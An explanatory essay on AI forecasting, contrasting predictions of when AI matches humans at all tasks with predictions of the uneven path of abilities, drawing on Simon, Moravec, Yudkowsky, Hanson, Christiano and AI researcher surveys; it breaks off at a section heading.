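# Why AI forecasts picture the finished system, and what a long period of uneven near-human ability would look like

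## What is the difference between forecasting the endpoint and forecasting the path?

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches human ability at different tasks in different years, and not in the order people learn them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem connected with prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Two weeks later, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a purpose-built robot that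 had recently folded towels for an 18-hour shift in a French industrial laundry. It succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, at 68 percent of a human worker's pace.

Many AI forecasts are *endpoint forecasts*, which predict when AI will match or beat people at all or nearly all tasks. Forecasting the path means predicting which abilities will come first and how long the gaps between them will be. An *intermediate state* is any period in which AI matches or beats people at some tasks but not others. The world has been in one at least since machines overtook people at arithmetic, so the open questions are how long it will last and what it will contain.

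### The endpoint is the latest of many dates

The usual definition of the endpoint comes from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A fuller version of the question, which AI Impacts (2014) reproduces, excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concerns feasibility, not adoption.

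Some respondents to the 2017 survey were asked about jobs instead. They estimated when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people, a point the surveys call *full automation of labour*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions should get similar answers. If the answers differ, the gap is a *framing effect*, a difference caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. The survey also included 32 *milestones*, single tasks that each got a separate forecast date. Outside the surveys, the most common term for the endpoint is *AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which loosely means AI with about as broad a range of abilities as a person.

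These definitions require AI to do every task as well as people do. Each task has its own arrival date, the year in which AI first meets that standard. If the arrival dates are T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, the endpoint is the latest of them, max(T₁, …, Tₙ).

Suppose machines become able to do four tasks, one each in 2025, 2026, 2030 and 2040. A forecast that put the endpoint at 2040 would be exactly right, but it would be just as right if the first three tasks had arrived in 2037, 2038 and 2039. On the first timeline, people spend fifteen years alongside partly capable machines, which can do three of the four tasks for the last ten of those years, whereas on the second the whole transition takes three years. The endpoint also doesn't determine which task comes last, since four tasks can arrive in 24 different orders.

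The decade from 2030 to 2040 in the first history is a small example of a *plateau*, a long period in which AI stays at or above human level in many tasks and below it in others. Progress can continue during a plateau, since the three finished abilities could keep improving every year while the fourth lags.

The endpoint also depends entirely on the slowest task. If the fourth task slips to 2060, the forecast of 2040 is wrong by twenty years, even though nothing before 2040 has changed. Removing the fourth task from the list moves the endpoint to 2030. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a conference talk from October 2025, Toner describes a similar shift in the definition of AGI, from AI that can do everything a person can do to AI that can do just about all the *cognitive* tasks. Under the newer definition, the endpoint no longer depends on physical tasks such as laundry.

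The task that takes AI longest may not matter much. AI Impacts gives the example of waiters. If a small part of the public prefers a human waiter, AI cannot entirely compete for that job, but this makes little difference to anything else. In principle, a job like that could delay a strict endpoint, one that requires AI to compete fully for every job, for decades.

An endpoint forecast is still informative, because it sets a latest date for every task on the list. If that date is close, it also limits how much the path can vary. Someone who at the end of 2026 expects the endpoint in 2028 has to fit everything that remains into two years, while a forecast of 2060 leaves more than three decades undescribed.

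Arrival dates are also a simplification, as chess shows. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *relative ability* compares machines with people one domain at a time. In 1966 a chess computer could do nothing that a human master could not. By 1991 a program on a home computer was about level with a strong amateur, and by 2006 the machine always won, but human advice stopped improving its play only around 2016. There are therefore several defensible dates for when computers reached human level at chess, spread over fifteen years or more, depending on which human they are compared with.

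The opening examples have the same problem. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so the proof does not strictly meet the survey's condition that the machine be unaided. The towel robot is slower than a person, but as DeGeurin notes, it needs no sleep or breaks, and whether it folds "more cheaply" depends on wages and the robot's price. These ambiguities make individual dates uncertain by years, but the gaps between tasks can be decades, so the four-task picture still holds.

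### Ten forecasts of 80 percent

Now suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80 percent chance of being able to do each of ten tasks by 2035. What is the chance that it will be able to do all ten by then?

The chance that all ten tasks have arrived is about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power) if the tasks are independent, and 80 percent if they always arrive together. The ten separate forecasts are compatible with any figure from zero to 80 percent. It would be zero if, for example, developers always neglected at least one of the ten.

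The expected number of tasks done by 2035 is eight in both cases. But the chance that some of the ten are done by then and others are not is about 89 percent if the tasks are independent, and zero if they arrive together. Someone who pictures a single machine with all ten abilities, and gives it the same 80 percent chance that each ability had separately, is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the abilities come as a package.

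The same thing happens with dates. Suppose each of the ten tasks is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the twenty years from the start of 2027, so the median date for each is the start of 2037. If all ten arrive together, the median endpoint is also 2037. If they arrive independently, the median date for the first is in 2028 and for the last is in 2045. A transition of that length can result from the independence of ten uncertain dates, without any special obstacle.

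The tasks are connected, however. The same model may write code, translate and give legal advice, and a better way of training it can improve all three at once. Even a modest shared cause makes it much more likely that all ten tasks are achieved together. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of a general advance by 2035 that delivers all ten, and that without it each task has an independent one-in-three chance. Each task still has an 80 percent chance overall (0.7 plus a third of 0.3). But the chance of all ten is now 70 percent, much closer to the 80 percent it would be if they always arrived together than to the 11 percent it would be if they were fully independent.

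Much of the disagreement about AI's path is about how strong this tie is. At the extreme, researchers call a task *AI-complete* if doing it would require solving all of human-level intelligence first. If all ten tasks on the list were AI-complete, a machine that could do one could do the rest, and 80 percent would be the right answer. If none were, a machine could do any one of them and still fail at the others.

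Williams describes two readings of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which differ on how strongly the ability to produce it correlates with other abilities. On the first, the proof is strong evidence of a great many other abilities, so AI that can produce it must be close to superintelligence. On the second, the kind of intelligence the proof required does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

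### Why "human-level at everything" means superhuman at most things

In the four-task example, the machine catches up with people at the last task in 2040, fifteen years after it passed them at the first. Unless progress on the first task stopped, the machine is by then far ahead of people there, and the same goes for the tasks of 2026 and 2030. AI Impacts argued more generally that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at each of a diverse set of skills, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them, and may look less "human-level" than "very super-human".

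*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *capability profile* for a system's level at each of a list of tasks or abilities, here compared with people. To put different tasks on one scale, Morris and colleagues subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread). A result of 2 means two standard deviations better than the average person, or the average expert if experts are the comparison. They cap the results at a limit such as plus or minus 3 so that one extreme score can't outweigh the rest.

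*Jaggedness* is how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human pattern. People are uneven too, so a machine with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. The proposed index of jaggedness is the standard deviation of the scaled results across all the tasks. A machine scores zero if it is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a test of visual puzzles, giving it an index of 1.5 on those two tasks.

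If each ability keeps improving by half a standard deviation a year after it passes the human average (an invented but not extravagant rate), the 2040 machine's four abilities are 7.5, 7, 5 and 0 standard deviations above that average. With the cut-off at 3, its index is 1.3, not far below the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The machine reaches the endpoint when its weakest ability reaches the human average, and its abilities can still be uneven at that point.

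The claim holds for most tasks, but not all. People can already do some tasks as well as they can be done. *Relative ability* observes that a person can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will ever do better. Developers might also stop improving an ability once it is good enough to sell.

Progress in AI may never produce a machine with roughly the balance of talents of a capable colleague, which is what many people imagine when they hear "human-level AI". In the example, the 2025 machine is at human level in one task and below it in three, and the 2040 machine is at human level in one task and far above it in three. There is no year in which all four abilities are close to human level. The wiki entry advises against the term "human-equivalent" for this reason, and calls a human-style balance of abilities "pragmatically unlikely".

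AI Impacts considered a looser definition of human-level AI, in which a machine is competitive with a person overall but has some superhuman talents and lacks some skills. It found this definition hard to make meaningful, because companies will already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, and by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. It kept the strict definition but warned that predictions about human-level AI may start to come true before any machine technically qualifies.

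*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), reaches a related conclusion about the period after human-level AI. If AI progress keeps accelerating, it might be more accurate to picture a series of transformative changes than a single transformative step when AGI arrives. The four-task example adds a series of changes leading up to human-level AI.

### The complaint against skipping to the end

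The critics mostly object to a habit of thought. Toner, who works on AI policy at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. Bradley is wary of the tendency to extrapolate a solid trend to its limit, take the destination as settled, and assume that it "doesn't matter very much how, or what happens along the way".

Toner illustrates the habit with a conversation in which one person argues that businesses will adopt AI slowly because they have to rework their procedures around it. Another replies that this will be true only until there are "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do whatever a human remote worker does, after which businesses won't need to rework anything. The reply might be correct, but it covers only what comes after the slow period and leaves out everything that firms, workers and governments do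 during it.

Toner, who trained as a chemical engineer, illustrates the difference with an example from fluid dynamics. If a fluid sits between a hot plate below and a cold plate above, anyone who knows some thermodynamics can predict that mixing will end with one even temperature throughout. But a simulation of the turbulent case shows swirls and eddies along the way, with patches of intense heat and cold lasting until quite late. Knowing the final temperature doesn't help much in describing what happens to a molecule before then. Toner wants forecasters to ask in what order AI abilities will come, how far apart in time, and how intensively people will be able to use each one when it arrives.

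Commenters on AI forums have raised a related objection to forecasting a single date. They question why AI would overtake people at around the same time in developing new chip-making methods, repairing equipment in the field and proving theorems, even if it some day becomes better than every person at every useful task.

Toner stresses that continued jaggedness is consistent with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run, and with severe disruption in the short run, so the argument isn't scepticism about AI. Toner expects the jaggedness to last, partly because current training works best on *verifiable tasks*, whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as writing a formal proof. This claim about the path is compatible with almost any date for the endpoint.

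The complaint combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether forecasters do this, why they do it, and whether it is a mistake.

We can check whether forecasters focus on the finished system by looking at survey questions, scenarios and the bets people make. The 2017 survey included 32 milestones alongside HLMI, so the criticism cannot be that nobody asks about individual abilities. It would have to be that these abilities get less attention, or that people do not take them into account when they picture the finished system.

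A failure of imagination is only one possible reason forecasters focus on the endpoint. A forecaster might expect the abilities to arrive close together, for instance because AI that can automate AI research will quickly fix its own remaining weaknesses. Toner counts this among the views that expect jaggedness to go away, and grants that it may be right. Or a forecaster might agree that the path matters but find it too hard to predict. Ten tasks can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, and the first implication Toner draws from taking jaggedness seriously is that the range of possible futures explodes.

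Whether it is a mistake to forecast only the endpoint depends partly on the correlation between tasks and partly on what the forecast is for. Someone who wants to know when machines could do the last remaining human job needs only the endpoint date. A government worried about engineered viruses needs the date of one ability, and the endpoint may come far too late to help. For policy, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching particular capabilities, including expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, rather than AGI. It points out that an AI system could be a national security concern and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes.

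## Who expected human-level AI to arrive whole, and who expected it in parts?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found the field of AI, predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work a man can do". This is probably the most famous endpoint forecast in AI. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* lists it as a failure because no machine could do arbitrary human work in 1985. Simon already held this view in a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, which *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes. He expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

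Simon also forecast the order in which machines would match human abilities. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses a 1960 essay in which Simon asked whether machines would manage the corporation. He made another endpoint forecast there, that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to replace people in every function of an organisation. But he expected problem-solving to come first. Duplicating the brain's problem-solving would probably take less than a decade, while "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs".

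After making his famous endpoint forecast, Simon asked what people would do once machines could do everything. He answered with *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better outright. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. He expected executives to leave investment decisions to the computer and deal with employees' grievances themselves. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* cites Simon's 1965 work for the conclusion that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity.

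Simon's dates were wrong by about half a century, but the order he predicted looks good in 2026, when a language model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and a towel-folding robot still works more slowly than a person. Langlois adds an economic reason for machines to stay uneven. People can simplify a machine's surroundings instead of building one that copes with any surroundings, as railway companies did when they laid tracks for locomotives that couldn't cross rough ground. Langlois concluded that it would therefore keep making economic sense to build machines that are "idiots-savants". The towel robot fits that description, but language models fit it less well, since companies have found it worthwhile to train one broad model and sell it for many different jobs.

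### Tasks that seemed to need everything else first

Simon's confidence is easier to understand given that many researchers expected a machine that could do one hard task to be able to do the others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist says the attitude in the 1960s was that anything that can play chess must be smart, so if we can solve chess, we can do anything. Chess programs later beat every human player without learning to do anything else.

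People kept the belief but applied it to other tasks. In the 1980s Fanya Montalvo coined the term *AI-complete* by analogy with *NP-complete*. That label, from the theory of computation, describes a family of problems for which a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all the others. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives two examples of AI-complete problems: seeing as well as a person, and understanding and speaking a natural language as well as a person.

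Translation shows why people expected human-level AI to arrive whole. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a machine can't reliably translate "the box was in the pen" unless it knows that boxes fit inside playpens and not inside writing pens. Such knowledge has no obvious boundary, so perhaps a good translator has to know most of what an educated adult knows. If so, there can't be a period when machines have mastered language and little else.

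The analogy with NP-completeness is loose. Mathematicians show that a problem is NP-complete by giving a method for converting other problems into it, and nobody has a method for converting folding a towel into translating a sentence. Language models now translate well but are still poor at many other things, so translation did not require all of human intelligence. The Jargon File entry's remark about context has held up better. According to the entry, vision and language "may appear to be modular", but every attempt to solve them up to 2003 had failed because of the amount of context they seem to require. Training on text about nearly everything eventually worked for language, and the resulting models could do far more than translate.

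### From the village idiot to Einstein

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different reason for expecting machines to pass through the human range quickly. He thought the range was small. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from 2008, he drew intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and a long stretch to the right of them. In everyday life, the line seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein.

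The argument is that Einstein and the village idiot have brains of almost the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with minor genetic differences at most. By that measure, the distance between them is tiny compared with the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

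The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this view to a wide audience in a 2015 TED talk. He described AI reaching the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, then that of a chimpanzee after many more, then that of the village idiot, and "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the physicist. In this account, the period when machines are roughly as clever as we are is very short.

Yudkowsky's line measures distance between designs, while Bostrom's measures time. To infer time from distance, we have to assume that developers move through the space of designs at a fairly steady pace and don't slow down in the human part of it. Chess fits this assumption poorly, because chess programs took about fifteen years to get from strong amateur to unbeatable, even though players' brains are as alike as anyone else's.

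An older argument of Bostrom's helps to explain the appeal of using a single dimension. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field" and estimated when it would arrive from trends in hardware. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and signals of about five bits cross each synapse 100 times a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated a lower estimate, 10¹⁴, from the retina. If processor speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom concluded that there was a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

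A calculation like this produces one date because it starts from one number, the computing power of a whole brain. It can't be used to predict whether machines will prove theorems before they can cook. For the software, Bostrom looked to machines that learn as a child does, and guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. He added that this approach would be unexpectedly hard if each mental function turned out to depend on its own hopelessly complicated inborn wiring.

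The line also has a slow version, in which progress is gradual. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario where computers gain two IQ points a year. They match chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, average people in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, which leaves fifty years when some people are still cleverer than the machines and can work with them as equals. Yet at every date the machine has a balanced, human-style mind. People who argued over the line mostly argued about how fast AI would improve, which is a separate question from how evenly it would improve.

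Language models fit badly at the lower end of the line from mouse-level to human-level AI. Bostrom described mouse-level AI as something that could navigate cluttered surroundings as well as a mouse can, and placed it many years before human-level AI. But language models were passing law exams in 2023, when robots were still clumsier than mice in cluttered rooms.

### A common core of intelligence

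Yudkowsky also argued that something in the human brain must be general. According to the 2008 essay, evolution adapted people to chase deer, throw spears and argue for a larger share of the meat, but they later used the same brains to do physics, which had never helped their ancestors survive or reproduce. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky attributed this generality to a relatively simple core structure rather than a collection of unrelated special-purpose tricks.

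*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in a debate that began in 2008, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, once an AI could improve itself. If he is right, partly capable machines have some of the tricks of intelligence but little of its core, and the period in which we have only such machines could end abruptly.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses a similar idea, which it calls "one algorithm", and notes that it can lead to two different forecasts. If nobody has found the algorithm yet, we might expect a jump when somebody does. But deep learning (training large neural networks on data) might already be the algorithm. The remaining work would then mostly be adding hardware, which would traditionally suggest continuous progress. AI Impacts found the case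 for a jump weak, because people have invented many simple things before, and single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare. AI Impacts had verified around five in the history of technology.

Language models support the idea of a core more than its critics expected. Developers train a network to predict the next word, and it learns to translate, summarise and write code without anyone designing a module for each. But language models give much less support to Yudkowsky's account of how the core would be found. He expected better algorithms to matter far more than computing power, and estimated in the debate that a mind about as smart as a person could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Existing models came from enormous increases in computing power, and each new generation has had some abilities far ahead of others.

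### Moravec's rising water

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Evolution explains why people usually expect the opposite. Seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we aren't very good at it.

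Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec compared the advance of computers to a slow flood over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem-proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Moravec thought the peaks would go under in about another half-century, so he pictured a long period in which computers matched some human abilities but not others before they matched them all.

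How long that state lasts depends on how far apart the lowest and highest tasks are and how fast the water rises. If the tasks span 20 metres and the water rises one metre a year, the flood takes twenty years to get from the first task to the last. At ten metres a year, it takes two. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up greatly can therefore accept every detail of Moravec's landscape and still picture human-level AI arriving more or less whole. Bostrom's line amounts to saying that the landscape is nearly flat across the human range, so even a modest rise covers it.

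The Riemann proof and the towel robot fit Moravec's broad picture, but other results don't fit its details. Moravec put social interaction among the hardest abilities for machines, but fluent conversation, a large part of it, came early. He put chess and theorem-proving together at a lower level of difficulty, but a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and computers took almost thirty more years to prove the most famous open conjectures.

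The image also has a single water level, which implies that any machine that can do a high task can do all the lower ones. In practice, developers can improve AI at one low task without improving it at another. For example, current training favors tasks whose results can be verified, regardless of how long ago our ancestors acquired the skill.

### Many tools, or many services

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, doubts that intelligence has much of a core to find. Hanson sees most of the value in what people learn at school and on the job, in what helps companies, and in one nation's advantages over another as coming from many specific things, with relatively little coming from the most general ones. Innovation follows the same pattern, with many small improvements and a few large ones. Hanson expects the same of intelligence, and thinks brains are smart because they contain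 many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and use many at once for each task.

In the 2019 interview, Hanson suggests that the opposite impression comes from academics, who like simple, powerful theories and take the best academics as their model of intelligence. They look at John von Neumann, an exceptionally versatile mathematician, and assume he must have had about five things that were better than other people's, not a hundred thousand. Hanson accepts the view that people pulled ahead of chimpanzees by becoming able to accumulate culture. This may have needed only modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements, with no new brain architecture.

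If Hanson is right, the intermediate state will last a long time, and nearly all the work will be done during it. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He did not think an impressive result such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, meant that the rest of human-level ability was near, because an experienced researcher could list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier than other problems.

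Language models are a problem for this view because they are a single tool that turned out to be useful almost everywhere. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world by hand, while Yudkowsky thought it had next to no chance. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson was still arguing in 2023 that technologies which broadly improve abilities are rare, which may be true but matters less once one has appeared.

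Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a different way AI could arrive in parts, as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Because one of the services is developing new services, the collection could eventually cover everything people do, and be superintelligent in that sense, without any single system being a general-purpose agent with its own goals. In the intermediate period, the collection would lack services for some tasks.

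This means we should measure the collection of systems rather than each system alone. If one system translates and another plays Go, the collection can do both, so its capability profile is the best score on each task across all its systems, provided that somebody sends each job to the right one. Today's AI products often work this way. A chatbot that makes mistakes when it predicts what a piece of code will do can get the answer right once it has a tool for running the code. Drexler's picture fits the underlying models less well. Many of the services now on sale are the same few general models with different instructions and tools, so they tend to share weaknesses and are less independent than they seem.

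### Gradual change and the slightly worse machine

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. Christiano also predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By the time output is growing that fast, AI would already have transformed the economy, so on this forecast the most dramatic change in living memory happens while AI is still at an intermediate stage.

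The main difficulty for gradualists, which Yudkowsky raised repeatedly, is that people and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only people have been to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't trying to produce creatures that are good at technology, so it could leave large and easy improvements unmade for a long time. He argued that AI developers are trying to build capable systems, so they will make such improvements as soon as they can. AI Impacts makes a similar reply, and adds that human success may owe more to groups that share ideas through language than to superior individuals.

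AI can improve gradually without arriving in parts. A machine that got better at every task together, by two IQ points a year, would still fit Christiano's view of gradual change. The two ideas are connected because people can often use a partly capable machine by filling its gaps themselves. AI Impacts gives the example of driving, where computers took over navigation long before they could drive. Route-finding won't suddenly improve when self-driving cars become common, because human drivers already use computer navigation.

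But people can't use some machine abilities this way. If a computer reacts very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't combine its reactions with their own steering. Its speed is worth little on the road until the computer gains the last skill it needs, and then it is suddenly worth a lot. So even when every ability improves smoothly, the usefulness of some can jump, and the size of the jump depends on how well people and machines can share a task.

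Language models have followed Christiano's pattern so far. Each generation was better than the one before, and companies were already selling the slightly worse version when the better one arrived. The economic part of his prediction hasn't been tested yet, because world output has never doubled in four years.

### The dispute over intelligence charts

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains a new version of the line from mouse to Einstein. Its chart plots effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) against time, and compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if effective compute grew by as much again, AI should make another jump as large as the one from preschool to high school, and by around 2027 it could plausibly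 do the work of an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner did consider the intermediate stages. He thought companies would need to do a lot of tedious work to fit half-finished systems into their business, and the drop-in remote worker might well arrive before they were done. Many companies would then skip the intermediate models, and the economic gains would come in a rush. The same argument appears in Toner's dialogue about slow adoption, and Aschenbrenner uses it to suggest that the intermediate stages matter less than one would think.

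The school ages summarise a real trend, since each model could do much more than the last. But a school age implies a whole set of abilities, and GPT-2's differed from a preschooler's. It could write several paragraphs of grammatical English on a given subject, which no preschooler can do, but it couldn't put on a coat or remember what happened at breakfast.

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that people and AI can't be placed on the same one-dimensional scale. The author had asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401. The same model could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages, but it had needed hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game. The author argued that no human upbringing could produce a person with this mix of abilities.

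Commenters raised several objections to this. One pointed out that language models process text in chunks called tokens rather than words, so counting words is for them a bit like a person trying to speak until they have used exactly 269 words beginning with T. Another reported that a model released the day after the post had passed the 269-word test. A third said that animals don't fit on a single scale either, since a chimpanzee is probably better than an athletic human at planning a route through the treetops. People still find it useful to rank animals from mouse to human.

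The best defence of the charts came from a commenter who accepted that AI abilities are spiky and develop in an unusual order, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If that is right, one variable describes progress reasonably well, because on a chart that starts with mice, five years of unevenness is about the thickness of the line. The defence is sound if the five-year estimate holds, but it justifies the charts only as a picture of the long-run trend. Predicting what a particular system will do next year requires the details that the line leaves out.

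People have never agreed on units for the horizontal axis, which makes such disputes hard to settle. *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* preserves the comments on Yudkowsky's original essay, where one reader proposed the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale on which people score about 13 and a superintelligence could reach 50. Another reader objected that the quotient doesn't measure intelligence.

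The 2025 post made one prediction that events have tested. Extrapolating from progress at the time, it predicted that AI would soon be superhumanly good at complex analysis and group theory but only moderately good at ordering pizza. Nineteen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in complex analysis.

### One training method, many abilities and large gaps

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges the 2008 debate by how surprised a believer in each man would have been by what happened next. It gives Hanson a slight advantage. Someone who believed Hanson would have been surprised that Cyc failed, while someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been surprised by how much computing power mattered and by how much different AI systems now have in common. Yudkowsky had looked at the variety of designs in 2008 and expected improvements to stay with the system that made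 them. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and they did. Most leading systems now use one kind of neural network, the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, text and images alike.

Many commenters disagreed with the scoring, and they argued about whether AI was arriving in parts. One recalled Hanson's model as implying that deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need its own custom engineering. Others thought Hanson's view that progress comes from many small contributions fit the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as a hundred little improvements. Another replied that the transformer is a simple idea and that most of the difference between the two models was scale. Both descriptions can be true, since one large idea and a hundred small ones may all be necessary.

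The convergence supports Hanson's side of the debate, but it is evidence against his picture of intelligence. If one design works for speech, text and images, then abilities have a shared cause, like the general advance in the example of the ten tasks, and they should tend to arrive together. They largely have. Translation, programming and exam-taking came within a few years of each other, from the same models, and people who expected a separate tool for each skill had no reason to predict that.

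Yet a shared cause has not produced balanced abilities. Morris and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the example of miscounted words, was far better at competition mathematics than at visual puzzles. The idea of a common core doesn't explain that gap. A supporter can say that the models don't yet have the core, or don't have enough of it, and that the gaps will close when they do. This can't be ruled out, but it makes the idea compatible with almost any capability profile along the way, and so of little use for forecasting one.

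Hanson's view has the opposite weakness, because it would have led people to expect many more gaps in ability than there are. It also doesn't specify which gaps to expect. Simon and Moravec were more specific. Both predicted that machines would be slow to acquire perception and the use of hands and legs, and they were largely right about hands.

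## What do experts say when asked about the whole and about its parts?

Few AI researchers have published a theory of how human-level AI will arrive, so the best evidence of what the field expects comes from surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and its collaborators ran three very similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and asked others when every job would be fully automatable, which they call full automation of labour. The two groups' answers were 69 to 104 years apart, depending on the survey.

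### How the surveys worked

AI Impacts sent the surveys to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 survey covered two of them, NIPS and ICML, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 of 1,634 people responded, or 21 percent. In 2022 the researchers returned to the same two conferences and got 738 responses. In 2023 they added four more venues and got 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues believe the 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, final version October 2025).

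The response rates were 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, which could bias the results if people with strong views about AI were keener to take part. The invitations gave few clues about the content, however, and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) explains that the researchers offered everyone $50 after a pilot study with and without payment. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and the whole survey took about 16 minutes. People with strong views probably didn't dominate the sample, then, but most of the answers were quick guesses by people who specialise in AI and not in forecasting.

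Each respondent gave three points on a curve, for example the years by which HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The even-odds date is the year when that average reaches 50 percent.

Averaging the dates themselves would not work, because some people answered "never", which the researchers recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024) reexamined the raw 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people who gave a date for an even chance of full automation, the mean was 784,000 years and the median was 70 years.

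In 2016 the even-odds date was 45 years away for HLMI and 122 years away for full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues give the calendar dates for all three surveys:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
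| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The answers differ much less about the earliest plausible date. The 10 percent dates are only 10 to 21 years apart.

### One job later than every task

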